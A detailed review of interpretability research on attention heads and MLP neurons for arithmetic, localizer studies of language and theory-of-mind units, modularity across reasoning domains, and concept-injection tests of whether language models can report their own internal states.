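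*Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on models that process both images and text, only partly repeats the pattern. It tested eight similar functions in six models. The selected heads usually mattered more than random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant in at least 11 of the 48 comparisons, including two for mathematics. On arithmetic questions about pictures of objects, removing the maths heads cut one model's score from 94% to zero and another's from 93% to 13%. A third model's score fell only from 70% to 59%, and a fourth's rose from 20% to 29%.

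### What the two maths heads carry

None of these experiments identifies what L16H21 and L15H13 do. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already examined both heads in Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 represents every whole number up to about 1,000 as one token, so it has to produce the answer, 158, in a single step.

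When the researchers patched in activations from other prompts, such as "21 + 17 =", very few attention heads had a large effect on the answer, while most MLP layers had some effect. For addition, subtraction and division, a circuit of six heads and all the MLP layers reproduced at least 96% of the model's performance with every other head fixed at its average output. Multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 90%.

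Three heads belong to the circuits for all four operations. At the equals sign, L16H21 attends to the first number, L15H13 to the second and L2H2 to the operator. To test whether these heads also carry partial results, Nikankin and colleagues blocked earlier attention from moving information into the positions the heads read. The circuit performed as well as before, so each head seems to carry information only about the token it attends to.

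The calculation happens in the MLP layers that follow Bair and colleagues' two maths heads. Probes could read the answer accurately only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onwards. The heads therefore do no arithmetic themselves, but they are necessary for it because removing them deprives the later MLP layers of the numbers they need.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, provide separate evidence of when the numbers arrive. They used Llama 3 8B and sums of three numbers, and restricted the model in three stages:

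- **Layers 0 to 14.** They replaced the vector at each position with its average over many other sums that had the same token there. The vector for "42" could still represent 42 and the general form of the problem, but nothing about the other numbers.
- **Layers 15 and 16.** Only the last position could attend to the numbers.
- **Layers 17 to 31.** The last position had to finish alone. As in the two layers before, every position could still attend to itself and to the token that opens the text.

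The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the additions that the intact model had solved. The researchers could remove 59 of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 and keep 95.5% accuracy. Among the five that remained, L16H21 attended to the first number, L15H13 to the second, and L15H3 to the third.

L2H2, the head that reads the operator, is missing from this list and from Bair and colleagues' seven lists. It is missing from this list because Mamidanna and colleagues averaged over sums with the same operators, which left the operator information in place. Its absence from Bair and colleagues' lists may mean that other heads can supply the operator when L2H2 is gone.

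The restricted model did just as well with wordings such as "The sum of 3 and 4 is". But it solved at most 2% of short word problems or Python programs that required the same additions and subtractions. Mamidanna and colleagues infer that understanding a story or a program requires additional components.

This can be reconciled with the drop in GSM8K performance when the two heads are removed. GSM8K consists of word problems, but models usually write out their working on it. Once Llama has written "36 / 3 =", the next step is a plain calculation, and the two heads can bring the numbers to the equals sign. Other components presumably handle the rest, such as determining that 36 should be divided by 3.

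### Many partial rules

Nikankin and colleagues patched single neurons to see how the MLP layers turn two numbers into an answer. They found that about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each layer from 16 onwards were enough to keep most of the performance. Any two operations shared only about half of their important neurons.

They then recorded how strongly each neuron responded to every pair of numbers. One neuron in layer 24 was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and its output made numbers in that range more likely. Such a neuron resembles an entry in a key-value memory, but its key is a numerical pattern instead of a phrase. Other neurons responded to numbers with a certain remainder (even numbers, for example), to certain digits, or to two equal numbers.

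No single rule of this kind gives the answer, but a few together can. For 226 − 68, suppose one neuron raises the logits of results from 150 to 180, another those of results ending in 8, and a third those of results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Of the numbers that fit the first two rules (158, 168 and 178), only 158 also fits the third. The real model combines many more neurons, each with a small effect. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", because the rules work side by side rather than as steps in a procedure such as long subtraction.

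An automatic test matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. A neuron matched a rule if the rule picked out at least 60% of the prompts that the neuron responded to most. The researchers drew up the types of rule by looking at the neurons first, which they acknowledge favours patterns people easily recognise.

Ablation gave stronger evidence. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on arithmetic problems that fit the rule by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and lowered it less on others. In a second experiment, the researchers used the two numbers and the correct result to predict which neurons each problem would depend on. Removing those neurons reduced performance far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. The same neuron can therefore matter for one subtraction and not for another, which is much finer detail than a benchmark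 score can show.

The account also partly explains the model's mistakes. On the sums Llama got wrong, the matching neurons together raised the logit of the correct answer a little less than on the sums it got right, even though there were slightly more of them.

All of this depends on the model treating a number as one token. Qwen models split numbers into digits, so two heads that each fetch a single token could not retrieve 226 and 68. Four of the five maths heads that Bair and colleagues selected in Qwen 2.5 7B were in the first two layers, whereas Llama's two heads are in the middle layers. Perhaps those early heads help to assemble digits into numbers, but no one has yet examined them as closely as L16H21 and L15H13.

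## Language and theory of mind

Arithmetic is fairly easy to trace through a network because a problem has a few numbers and one short answer. It is much harder to trace how a model understands a sentence or works out what another person believes. Several groups have therefore borrowed the localizer, a method from brain imaging that finds candidate units without requiring an account of what they compute.

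### How a localizer works

A brain scanner measures activity in voxels, which are small blocks of tissue. Many regions are active while a person reads, including those that handle vision, so activity alone doesn't show that a region processes language. To find language regions, neuroscientists use a localizer, which compares responses to two matched sets of stimuli. They show a participant ordinary sentences and strings of made-up words such as "LUT REE UMLY LOND". Both involve looking at letters, but only the sentences have grammar and meaning. The voxels that respond more strongly to sentences make up that person's language network.

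The theory-of-mind localizer uses false-belief stories and, as controls, false-photograph stories. In one false-belief story, a family leaves a tied game and doesn't learn that it later ended 5–3. The false-photograph stories also involve outdated information, but nobody holds it as a belief. In one, old books describe a country as prosperous, although a plague has since ruined its economy.

Brain injuries provide independent evidence for the language network. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Patients with damage confined to the language regions have serious trouble with language but largely keep the ability to do arithmetic, reason and attribute beliefs to others.

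*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) defines *formal linguistic competence*, the command of a language's rules and patterns, as the computations that take place in the human brain's language network. *Functional linguistic competence* is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people.

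### Language units in models

AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the language localizer to ten models with up to 13 billion parameters:

1. Give the model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, each 12 words long.
2. Record the residual stream after every layer, at the last token.
3. Calculate how strongly each coordinate of the stream distinguishes the two sets.
4. Select the coordinates with the highest scores, up to 1% of the total.

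The score is a t-statistic, the difference between the two averages divided by a measure of its uncertainty:

t = (mean for sentences − mean for non-words) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the coordinate's values in the two sets, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of stimuli. A "unit" in this method is one coordinate of the residual stream after one layer, so Llama 3 8B, with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per layer, has 131,072 units.

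The researchers then ablated the selected units and tested the models on three language benchmarks. The table shows the average score across models and benchmarks. The intact models averaged 73.3%.

| Share of units removed | Language units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | 61.0% | 73.1% |
| 1% | 44.8% | 70.9% |

Removing the language units severely disrupted free text. Without them, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still completed the phrase correctly when the same number of random units were removed instead. The language units also responded more to sentences than to arithmetic or computer code, as the human language network does. Small sets of language units predicted activity in that network better than random units did, but the advantage was not significant once the sets reached 0.5% of all units.

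*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) offers an alternative explanation. A few coordinates in a transformer have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even storing these outliers less precisely can ruin a model's performance. A method that looks for large differences in activation is likely to select them. Setting them to zero would then break the model even if they had nothing to do with language.

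Some of the scores for individual models fit this explanation. Removing only 46 language units from Gemma 2B lowered its average from 69.7% to 45.4%, whereas removing 163 from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its average by less than two points. In Gemma 2B, removing 0.5% of units at random barely changed the average, but removing 1% lowered it by nine points. If many units each contributed a little, the loss would probably be more gradual, so the sudden drop suggests that at least one of the three random draws included something the whole model depends on.

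The ablations also don't reproduce the pattern seen in aphasia. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand its input, and so can't do any task posed in words. The units are necessary for language, but the experiment doesn't show that they are specific to it.

### Theory-of-mind units

For theory of mind, AlKhamissi and colleagues used the neuroscientists' ten false-belief and ten false-photograph stories and averaged each unit's activation over all tokens. They tested ten models on ToMi, a set of short stories in which someone moves an object. A character who was absent during the move has a false belief about where the object is. The table shows accuracy on false-belief questions for seven of the models and the average for all ten.

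| Model | Intact | Theory-of-mind units removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 76.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 79.2% | 64.1% | 69.6% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 78.8% | 62.8% | 72.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 63.6% | 49.4% | 59.9% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 50.7% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97.8% | 93.5% | 92.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 81.8% | 77.1% | 46.9% |
| Average of ten models | 61.7% | 50.9% | 53.8% |

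In the first four models, removing the selected units did more harm than removing random ones. In Phi, both removals had the same effect, and in the smaller Qwen model, removing random units did far more harm. The researchers conclude that only some models have specialised units for theory of mind.

Even a large drop in accuracy on false-belief questions may not mean that a model has lost theory of mind. A model that always names the object's current location gets every true-belief question right, because in those the character saw the object move, and every false-belief question wrong. Phi moved towards this strategy after either ablation. Its true-belief score rose from 86% to at least 97% as its false-belief score collapsed. Llama 3.1 8B gives better evidence of a real loss, because its true-belief score stayed at 75%.

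The team also looked for a counterpart to the brain's multiple demand network, which responds more strongly to harder tasks of any kind. Their localizer selected units by comparing sums involving large numbers with sums involving small ones. In three of the ten models, removing these units reduced performance on difficult mathematics questions more than removing random units did. One of the three, Llama 2 13B, had scored only 29% when intact on questions with four options, where guessing would average 25%, so it had little ability to lose.

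### Do selective units matter more?

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested these two localizers more thoroughly, on 11 language models and five models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. In each model they zeroed the 1% of units with the highest t-values, the 1% with the lowest, or a random 1%, repeating the random choice 15 times. They measured theory of mind on three sets of false-belief questions (231 from ToMi, 686 from OpenToM and 642 from FANToM), and mathematics on one text benchmark and two with images.

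Removing the top units did not do significantly more harm than both controls on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, the text benchmark with 4,914 questions, removing the bottom units did significantly more harm than removing either the top or the random ones. Specificity was also poor, since the units from the arithmetic localizer mattered more than those from the theory-of-mind localizer on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks.

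Jamaa and colleagues describe the bottom units as the least involved in the task, but the very low t-values of these units are large negative ones. The units respond much more to the control stimuli than to the target stimuli, so they distinguish the two sets about as well as the top units do, which makes their result less surprising. Unselective units would have t-values near zero. The comparison of top and bottom units therefore shows that the direction of a unit's response is a poor guide to its importance, not that weakly selective units matter more than strongly selective ones. The comparison with random units remains a problem for the method.

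The small number of stories may explain some of the failure. With ten stories in each set and more than 100,000 units, many units will respond differently to the two sets by chance, and selecting the top 1% produces a "network" even if no unit truly distinguishes the sets. The arithmetic localizer used 100 problems in each set, so its selection should be less noisy. The tests also had limited power to detect moderate effects, since each model counted as one data point and only five models could be tested on the benchmarks with images.

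### A larger set of stories

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, addressed both problems. They used GPT-5 to write 1,400 new items modelled on material from brain-imaging studies, with 100 for each condition. The items covered false beliefs, economic games, moral responsibility, and irony and deceit. As controls, they ablated the units whose t-values were closest to zero.

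The study tested whether theory of mind relies on the same mechanisms as pragmatics, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Across 48 models, scores on the two were correlated at 0.68, and a model's theory of mind score predicted its pragmatics score better than its general language score did. The ablexperiments used 20 models and eight versions of the localizer, with effects estimated by regression. The table gives the estimated loss, with 95% intervals in brackets.

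| Tasks | Loss from removing theory-of-mind units | Additional loss compared with control units |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) |
| Pragmatics | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |

Removing the selected units impaired both abilities more than removing the controls did, as the researchers had predicted. But removing units that barely distinguished the stories still caused roughly three quarters of the loss. Only three of the eight localizers showed the additional loss when analysed separately, one of them marginally. Two of these used false-belief stories and the third used economic games. The localizers based on irony and deceit, which seem closest to pragmatics, did not show it.

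The evidence for specificity is weaker still. Removing the theory-of-mind units caused no clear loss on two general language benchmarks (0.13, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.35), but the loss on pragmatics was not clearly larger. The ablations also harmed entity tracking, such as remembering which box contains an apple, about as much as they harmed theory of mind. Following a false-belief story requires keeping track of an object and of who saw it move, so the units may serve tracking more generally. Such units would support both theory of mind and pragmatics without representing anyone's mental state.

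### Comparing circuits for grammar and reasoning

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits instead of using localizers, testing five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on ten tasks. The formal tasks included choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet" and forming the plural of an invented noun. The functional tasks included naming capitals, entity tracking and the indirect object task that researchers have studied in GPT-2 small. They did not test theory of mind, because models of this size are generally poor at social reasoning.

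For each task, the researchers estimated how much every connection between heads and MLP layers affected the answer. They then kept the most important connections, adding more until the circuit alone recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. If grammar has its own network, circuits for formal tasks should resemble one another more than they resemble circuits for functional tasks. Hanna and colleagues measured the resemblance in two ways:

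- **Overlap** is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either.
- **Cross-task faithfulness** is the share of performance on one task that the circuit for another task recovers.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 and 0.05, depending on direction |

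Circuit overlap gives little evidence of a shared network for formal tasks, because two grammar circuits overlap only slightly more than a grammar circuit and a reasoning circuit do. Cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well the circuit for one task recovers performance on another, separates the groups better. Automatically grouping the tasks by this measure placed all five formal tasks together. But a circuit for one formal task typically recovered only about a tenth of the performance on another, far less than a single language network for all of grammar would recover.

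Every circuit contained all the model's MLP layers, which Hanna and colleagues call an MLP backbone. They found that this backbone accounts for much of the overlap between circuits, though some overlap remained when they excluded it. Ablating a whole MLP layer could therefore harm both grammar and reasoning, even if its individual neurons were specialised.

### Four domains in larger models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked at those neurons. They used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (including code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each item had two versions with different right answers, such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table". They scored every MLP neuron at the last token before the answer:

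score = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the neuron's activation. A neuron therefore scores highly only if it responds differently to the two versions and the answer depends on that response. These scores approximate the results of activation patching for all neurons at once.

The researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. Two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of their neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for two tasks in different domains, by the same measure of overlap that Hanna and colleagues used. When the researchers grouped tasks automatically by shared neurons, the groups largely matched the four domains.

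They then tested the neurons important for one task on other tasks. While a model processed the original version of an item, they set these neurons to their values from the alternative version. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Domain | Same domain's neurons, same domain's tasks | Same domain's neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, this domain's tasks |
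|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language and formal reasoning dissociate clearly in both directions. The result for social reasoning is the weakest, and neither of its differences was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.15). The nine social tasks also measure a different capacity from false-belief stories, because none of them depends on a character having missed an event. They cover emotions, goals, relationships, norms and one simple kind of belief, in which a character can see where something is.

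Tasks in a domain also tend to use similar words, so a model might group them by topic alone. To check this, Han and colleagues used four measures of how similar the prompts were in wording or meaning. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the four domains and 0 is chance, grouping by neurons scored 0.78 and the best of these measures scored 0.39. But the measures didn't cover the answers. Most of the arithmetic tasks call for a number, and several of the social tasks call for an emotion. Neurons that promote a type of answer at the last token could produce part of the overlap without doing the reasoning.

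A second check used GPT-2 small, which can do most of the language tasks but almost none of the others. The check showed a division between language and the other tasks, but no clear division among the three kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues infer that the finer modules depend on a model's ability to solve the tasks. However, GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, so the method had little difference in behaviour to trace.

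### Why the studies of modularity disagree

Hanna and colleagues found almost no separation between domains when they measured overlap, while Han and colleagues found a fourfold difference. The size of the selected sets may explain much of this discrepancy. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. This ratio of 1.4 is close to the ratio for formal tasks in the circuit study (0.15 to 0.11).

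The two studies also used different criteria. Hanna and colleagues required a circuit to be nearly sufficient for its task, whereas Han and colleagues tested only the damage from changing a set of neurons. Both results could hold if each task depends most strongly on a few specialised neurons but also needs many less specialised parts. The choice of unit could matter too. Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with "neurons", by which they meant coordinates of the components' outputs. Arora and colleagues found much smaller circuits when they used the values inside MLP layers instead. Finally, the two studies used models of different sizes, so specialisation may increase with scale, but neither study tested this using the other's method.

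Han and colleagues disagree with AlKhamissi and colleagues about what happens to a model's other abilities when it loses its language units. In AlKhamissi and colleagues' study, models that lost these units could no longer do anything that involved words. Han and colleagues changed the language neurons and saw almost no effect on reasoning. But their main intervention keeps whatever the two versions of a problem have in common, so when the versions differ only in one number, the model can still read the rest of the problem. The intervention tests whether the neurons carry the detail that determines the answer, which is a much narrower role than supporting language in general.

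The findings on social reasoning are harder to reconcile. Han and colleagues place it in a domain of its own, whereas Tsvilodub and colleagues found that units selected with stories about people also matter for tracking objects. Han and colleagues' result is not statistically firm for social reasoning, and Tsvilodub and colleagues selected units by activation rather than by effect. A direct test would be to apply Han and colleagues' method to false-belief stories and to entity tracking, and check whether the same neurons matter for both.

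### From symptoms to functions

Neurologists infer what a brain region does partly from the kinds of mistakes patients make after damage to it. Han and colleagues took a similar approach with Qwen 2.5 32B, setting 5% of its neurons to zero and asking it to compare a rubber band left in a hot car with one kept at room temperature. When they zeroed language neurons, the model explained the physics correctly but made errors in grammar and word form. When they zeroed physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions, such as that the heat-aged band would return more closely to its original length.

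The result comes from one question and one model, but it has the form of a double dissociation, which general damage would not easily produce. The symptoms still don't show what the neurons compute. A model that reaches the wrong conclusion about a rubber band may have lost a fact about heat, the ability to apply it, or a signal that favours one type of answer over another.

Some symptoms are also misleading. Damage to a few outlier coordinates could produce the repeated syllables seen in Mistral, which look like a severe loss of language. Phi's failure on false-belief questions would suggest a loss of theory of mind if its true-belief score had not gone up. Llama 3.1 8B often repeated itself after Bair and colleagues removed a single early head, but this does not show that the head's function is to prevent repetition.

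In a model, the symptoms also depend on how the researcher causes the damage. Han and colleagues compared three replacement values for the same neurons in Qwen 2.5 32B. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on other tasks in the same domain.

| Replacement value | Language | Formal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Value from the alternative version | 19.6 | 32.9 |
| Average value | 6.2 | 8.0 |
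| Zero | 8.5 | 6.2 |

With the first two replacements, formal reasoning declines more than language, but with zeros, language declines more. The specialisation holds in each case, since tasks in other domains lost less than three points on average. However, the relative size of the two declines depends partly on the ablation method, so it can't by itself show which capacity depends more on its neurons.

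## Reporting on internal states

Han and colleagues set neurons to zero and judged the damage from the model's answer to a question about rubber bands. Other researchers change a model's activations and then ask it whether it has noticed the change. A correct answer could be evidence of introspection, provided the model had no other way of reaching it.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, counts a model's description of its own state as introspective awareness if it meets four criteria:

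- **Accuracy.** The description is true.
- **Grounding.** The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would lead to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer only because it learned to say so in training is accurate but not grounded.
- **Internality.** The influence runs through the model's activations and not through text it has already written. A model that notices an obsession by reading its own earlier sentences doesn't qualify.
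- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers that it is in the state before it reports it. If someone stimulates neurons that promote the word "love", a model may complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without having registered anything.

Lindsey tests for these with concept injection. To get a vector for "bread", the researcher records the model's activations on "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for other words. The researcher then adds this vector v to the residual stream h at one layer, with strength α:

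h′ = h + αv

Lindsey tells the model that someone may inject "thoughts" into it, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. Since the text is the same with and without an injection, any systematic difference in the answers must come from the activations. The fourth criterion is harder to test. Lindsey's indirect evidence is that a bread vector should promote words about bread, not the word "yes".

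At the best layer and strength, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials, before it had mentioned the word. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. In one failed trial with the vector for "ocean", the model denied noticing anything but added that the ocean was calm.

### The bias towards "yes"

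To check whether an injection makes a model more likely to say yes to any question, Lindsey injected the same vectors during unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers.

In Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, the bias toward "yes" explained all of the apparent detection (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting the Disturbance*). At the most favourable setting, injection raised the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19, which looked like 97.3% accuracy at detection. But injection raised it by 3.22 for unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across all settings, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

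Results for larger models are mixed. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3 235B. At the best layer, the model reported an injection 53.9% of the time, with no false alarms in 30 trials. But when the injection at that layer was strong, the model also claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates are lower than the detection rate, so a general bias toward saying yes doesn't explain the whole effect. At many other layers, the model was as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself.

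Asking the model to locate the injection avoids the problem, because a general bias toward answering "yes" can't help it pick the right place. When Hahami and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B which of ten sentences contained the injection, it answered correctly up to 88% of the time. This worked only for injections in early layers.

### MLP features that hold back "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that let Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, detect injected concepts. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 and replaced the output of each later MLP layer with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing layer 45's output had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. The layer 45 MLP was also the only component that raised detection significantly when they copied its output from an injected run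 into an ordinary one. Ablating whole attention layers had little effect.

The researchers examined the MLP layers using transcoders, auxiliary networks that approximate a layer's computation with more interpretable features. They found "gate" features that promote the answer "no" and are most active when nothing has been injected. They also found "evidence carriers" in earlier layers, which respond to injected vectors and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different carriers, but these act on the same set of gates.

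When Macar and colleagues reset the gate features to their values from uninjected runs, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injected runs into an uninjected run, the model falsely reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The gates are therefore necessary for much of the effect and partly sufficient for it. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and no small group of them had a large effect.

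Naming the concept relies mostly on other components. When the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, up to "The thought is about", resetting the gates lowered the rate of correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

Macar and colleagues also argue against a simple yes-bias. If detection depended on a single direction in the residual stream, a vector and its opposite could not both trigger it. They took the difference between the vectors for two easily detected concepts, and in 23.3% of such pairs, both the difference and its opposite triggered detection.

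Reluctance seems to explain part of the low detection rate. At a lower injection strength, removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

### Gate heads and router heads

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, object that a transcoder may not match the model's own computation, and that Macar and colleagues relied on a language model to grade free-form answers. Their own task needs neither a transcoder nor a language-model grader. The prompt lists ten labelled words, and the researchers inject a vector at one of them or at none. The model must answer with a label or "none", and the researchers score only the logits for the first token of the answer.

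The task has six versions, with digits, letters or number words as labels, either in order or shuffled. On average across the six versions, Qwen3 4B named the right position in 54% of injected trials, Llama 3.1 8B in 44% and Gemma 3 12B in 66%. They correctly answered "none" to 89%, 63% and 88% of prompts without an injection, respectively. The researchers used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so accuracy would be lower for ordinary concepts.

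At the end of the prompt, the activations show whether the model will report a position some layers before they clearly show which position it was. Zou and colleagues therefore searched for two groups of heads:

- **Gate heads** affect whether the model reports a change. An optimisation procedure chose 32 middle-layer heads whose outputs, when copied from an injected run into a clean one, most increased position reports. A second search chose 32 heads for the reverse effect. In each model, the two sets share 16 to 18 heads.
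- **Router heads** affect which position it reports. When the researchers patched heads one at a time, most had almost no effect on accuracy, but one or two in a single later layer stood out. In Llama, this was head 24 in layer 17.

Router heads attend to the token just after the injected word. When Zou and colleagues redirected this attention to the token after a different word, Qwen output the new position in 63% of trials, Llama in 70% and Gemma in 36%. The researchers had injected nothing at the new word, so these heads seem to pass on the position they attend to rather than evidence that something changed there.

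To separate the two roles, the researchers set each group's outputs to their values from a clean run or an injected run. The table shows how often the model answered "none" when there was an injection.

| Gate heads | Router heads | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Unmodified | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Injected | Clean | 49.3% | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| Clean | Injected | 76.3% | 53.9% | 73.7% |
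| Clean | Clean | 83.4% | 61.4% | 79.4% |

With clean gate heads, the models usually answered "none" even when the router heads supplied a position. In another experiment, the researchers started with a clean run, then replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3–5%.

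This is close to a double dissociation, but resetting the router heads also raised the share of "none" answers, by 6 to 14 points. The comparison is also between 32 gate heads and only one or two router heads, although 32 random heads from the same layers had less effect than the gate heads. Finally, while searching for the gate heads, the researchers fixed the router heads' attention on the right position, which steered the search towards heads that affect whether the model reports a change. The difference between the two groups is therefore partly a result of how the researchers chose them.

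Macar and colleagues found that attention hardly mattered, whereas Zou and colleagues found that a few dozen attention heads did. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this disagreement. In Lindsey's procedure, the injection continues through the model's answer, so an MLP layer can read the vector where the answer forms. In Zou and colleagues' task, the vector is at an earlier word, and only attention can carry information about it to the end. Zou and colleagues didn't study the MLP layers, which might well contribute too. The two kinds of "gate" also differ, since one is a transcoder feature that promotes "no" and the other is an attention head.

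### Carrying the signal and reporting it

Hahami and colleagues had also looked at attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, and found far more of them involved than Zou and colleagues, who found one router head in the same model. They injected a vector into one of five sentences at layer 2 and measured how attention from the end of the prompt changed. In all 32 heads in layer 3, attention always increased most towards the injected sentence. Of the model's 1,024 heads, 59% identified the injected sentence more often than chance.

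The two results are compatible because they measure different things. An injected vector changes the keys of every token in a sentence, so many heads may attend to that sentence more, whether or not the answer depends on those heads. Hahami and colleagues did not ablate or patch the heads. But patching heads one at a time would miss a signal that many of them carry redundantly, as in the OR case. Patching all 32 heads in layer 3 together would better test whether the report depends on them.

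*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could identify which of nine sentences contained an injection, and whether a probe could decode the answer from the model's activations. The activations contain this information even in an untrained network. The table shows results for OLMo 3 32B over the course of training, where chance is 11.1%.

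| Stage | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | Not reported |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Even with random weights, the model carried a trace of the injection to the end of the prompt. After a little training, the trace was easy to read, but the model could not yet report it. A head that carries such a trace this early can hardly be "for" introspection, since the model cannot yet introspect.

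The ability to report where an injection is thus develops before post-training, but Macar and colleagues found that the ability to report whether there is one develops later. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In a closely related OLMo model, false alarms fell to nearly zero only after preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour some answers over others. This order is consistent with the two reports depending on partly separate mechanisms.

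Models do not report some of their internal states. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and that researchers could decode at the position where the answer forms. The model reported the state no more often than matched controls, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

### Self-knowledge or anomaly detection?

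A model could pass these tests by detecting that something is unusual, without representing anything about itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's experiment the statements "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. They added trials in which the activations were unaltered but the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported injections in these trials too. When the researchers offered "manipulation of the text" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish the two kinds of trial.

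When Qwen3 235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is wrong and then guesses which concept was injected.

Models can even locate disturbances that have no content. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations for one of two sentences, either by adding random noise or by setting some activations to zero at random. All eight models could identify the disturbed sentence about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%. At moderate strengths the models still answered ordinary questions about the sentences correctly, so the disturbance did not simply draw them to one sentence regardless of the question.

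Zou and colleagues report contrary evidence. When they replaced concept vectors with random directions of the same length, the models named the right position in 0.8%, 6.7% and 0% of trials, and reported a position no more often than with no injection. They argue that a general anomaly detector would have responded to the random directions. But they had chosen concepts the models succeeded on and tuned the layer and strength to those concepts, and did neither for the random directions. Fornasiere and colleagues used a different test, in which they disturbed whole sentences at every layer and gave the models no option to answer "neither". A detector that is more sensitive to some directions than others could produce both groups' results.

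*Latent Introspection* (2026) also argues against a purely general detector. Injecting a concept earlier in the conversation raised the probability of the model answering "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%, yet its outputs contained up to 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, about half the maximum. Lederman and Mahowald reply that injecting a concept makes related words more likely anyway, so the outputs may contain this information without the model recognising the injection.

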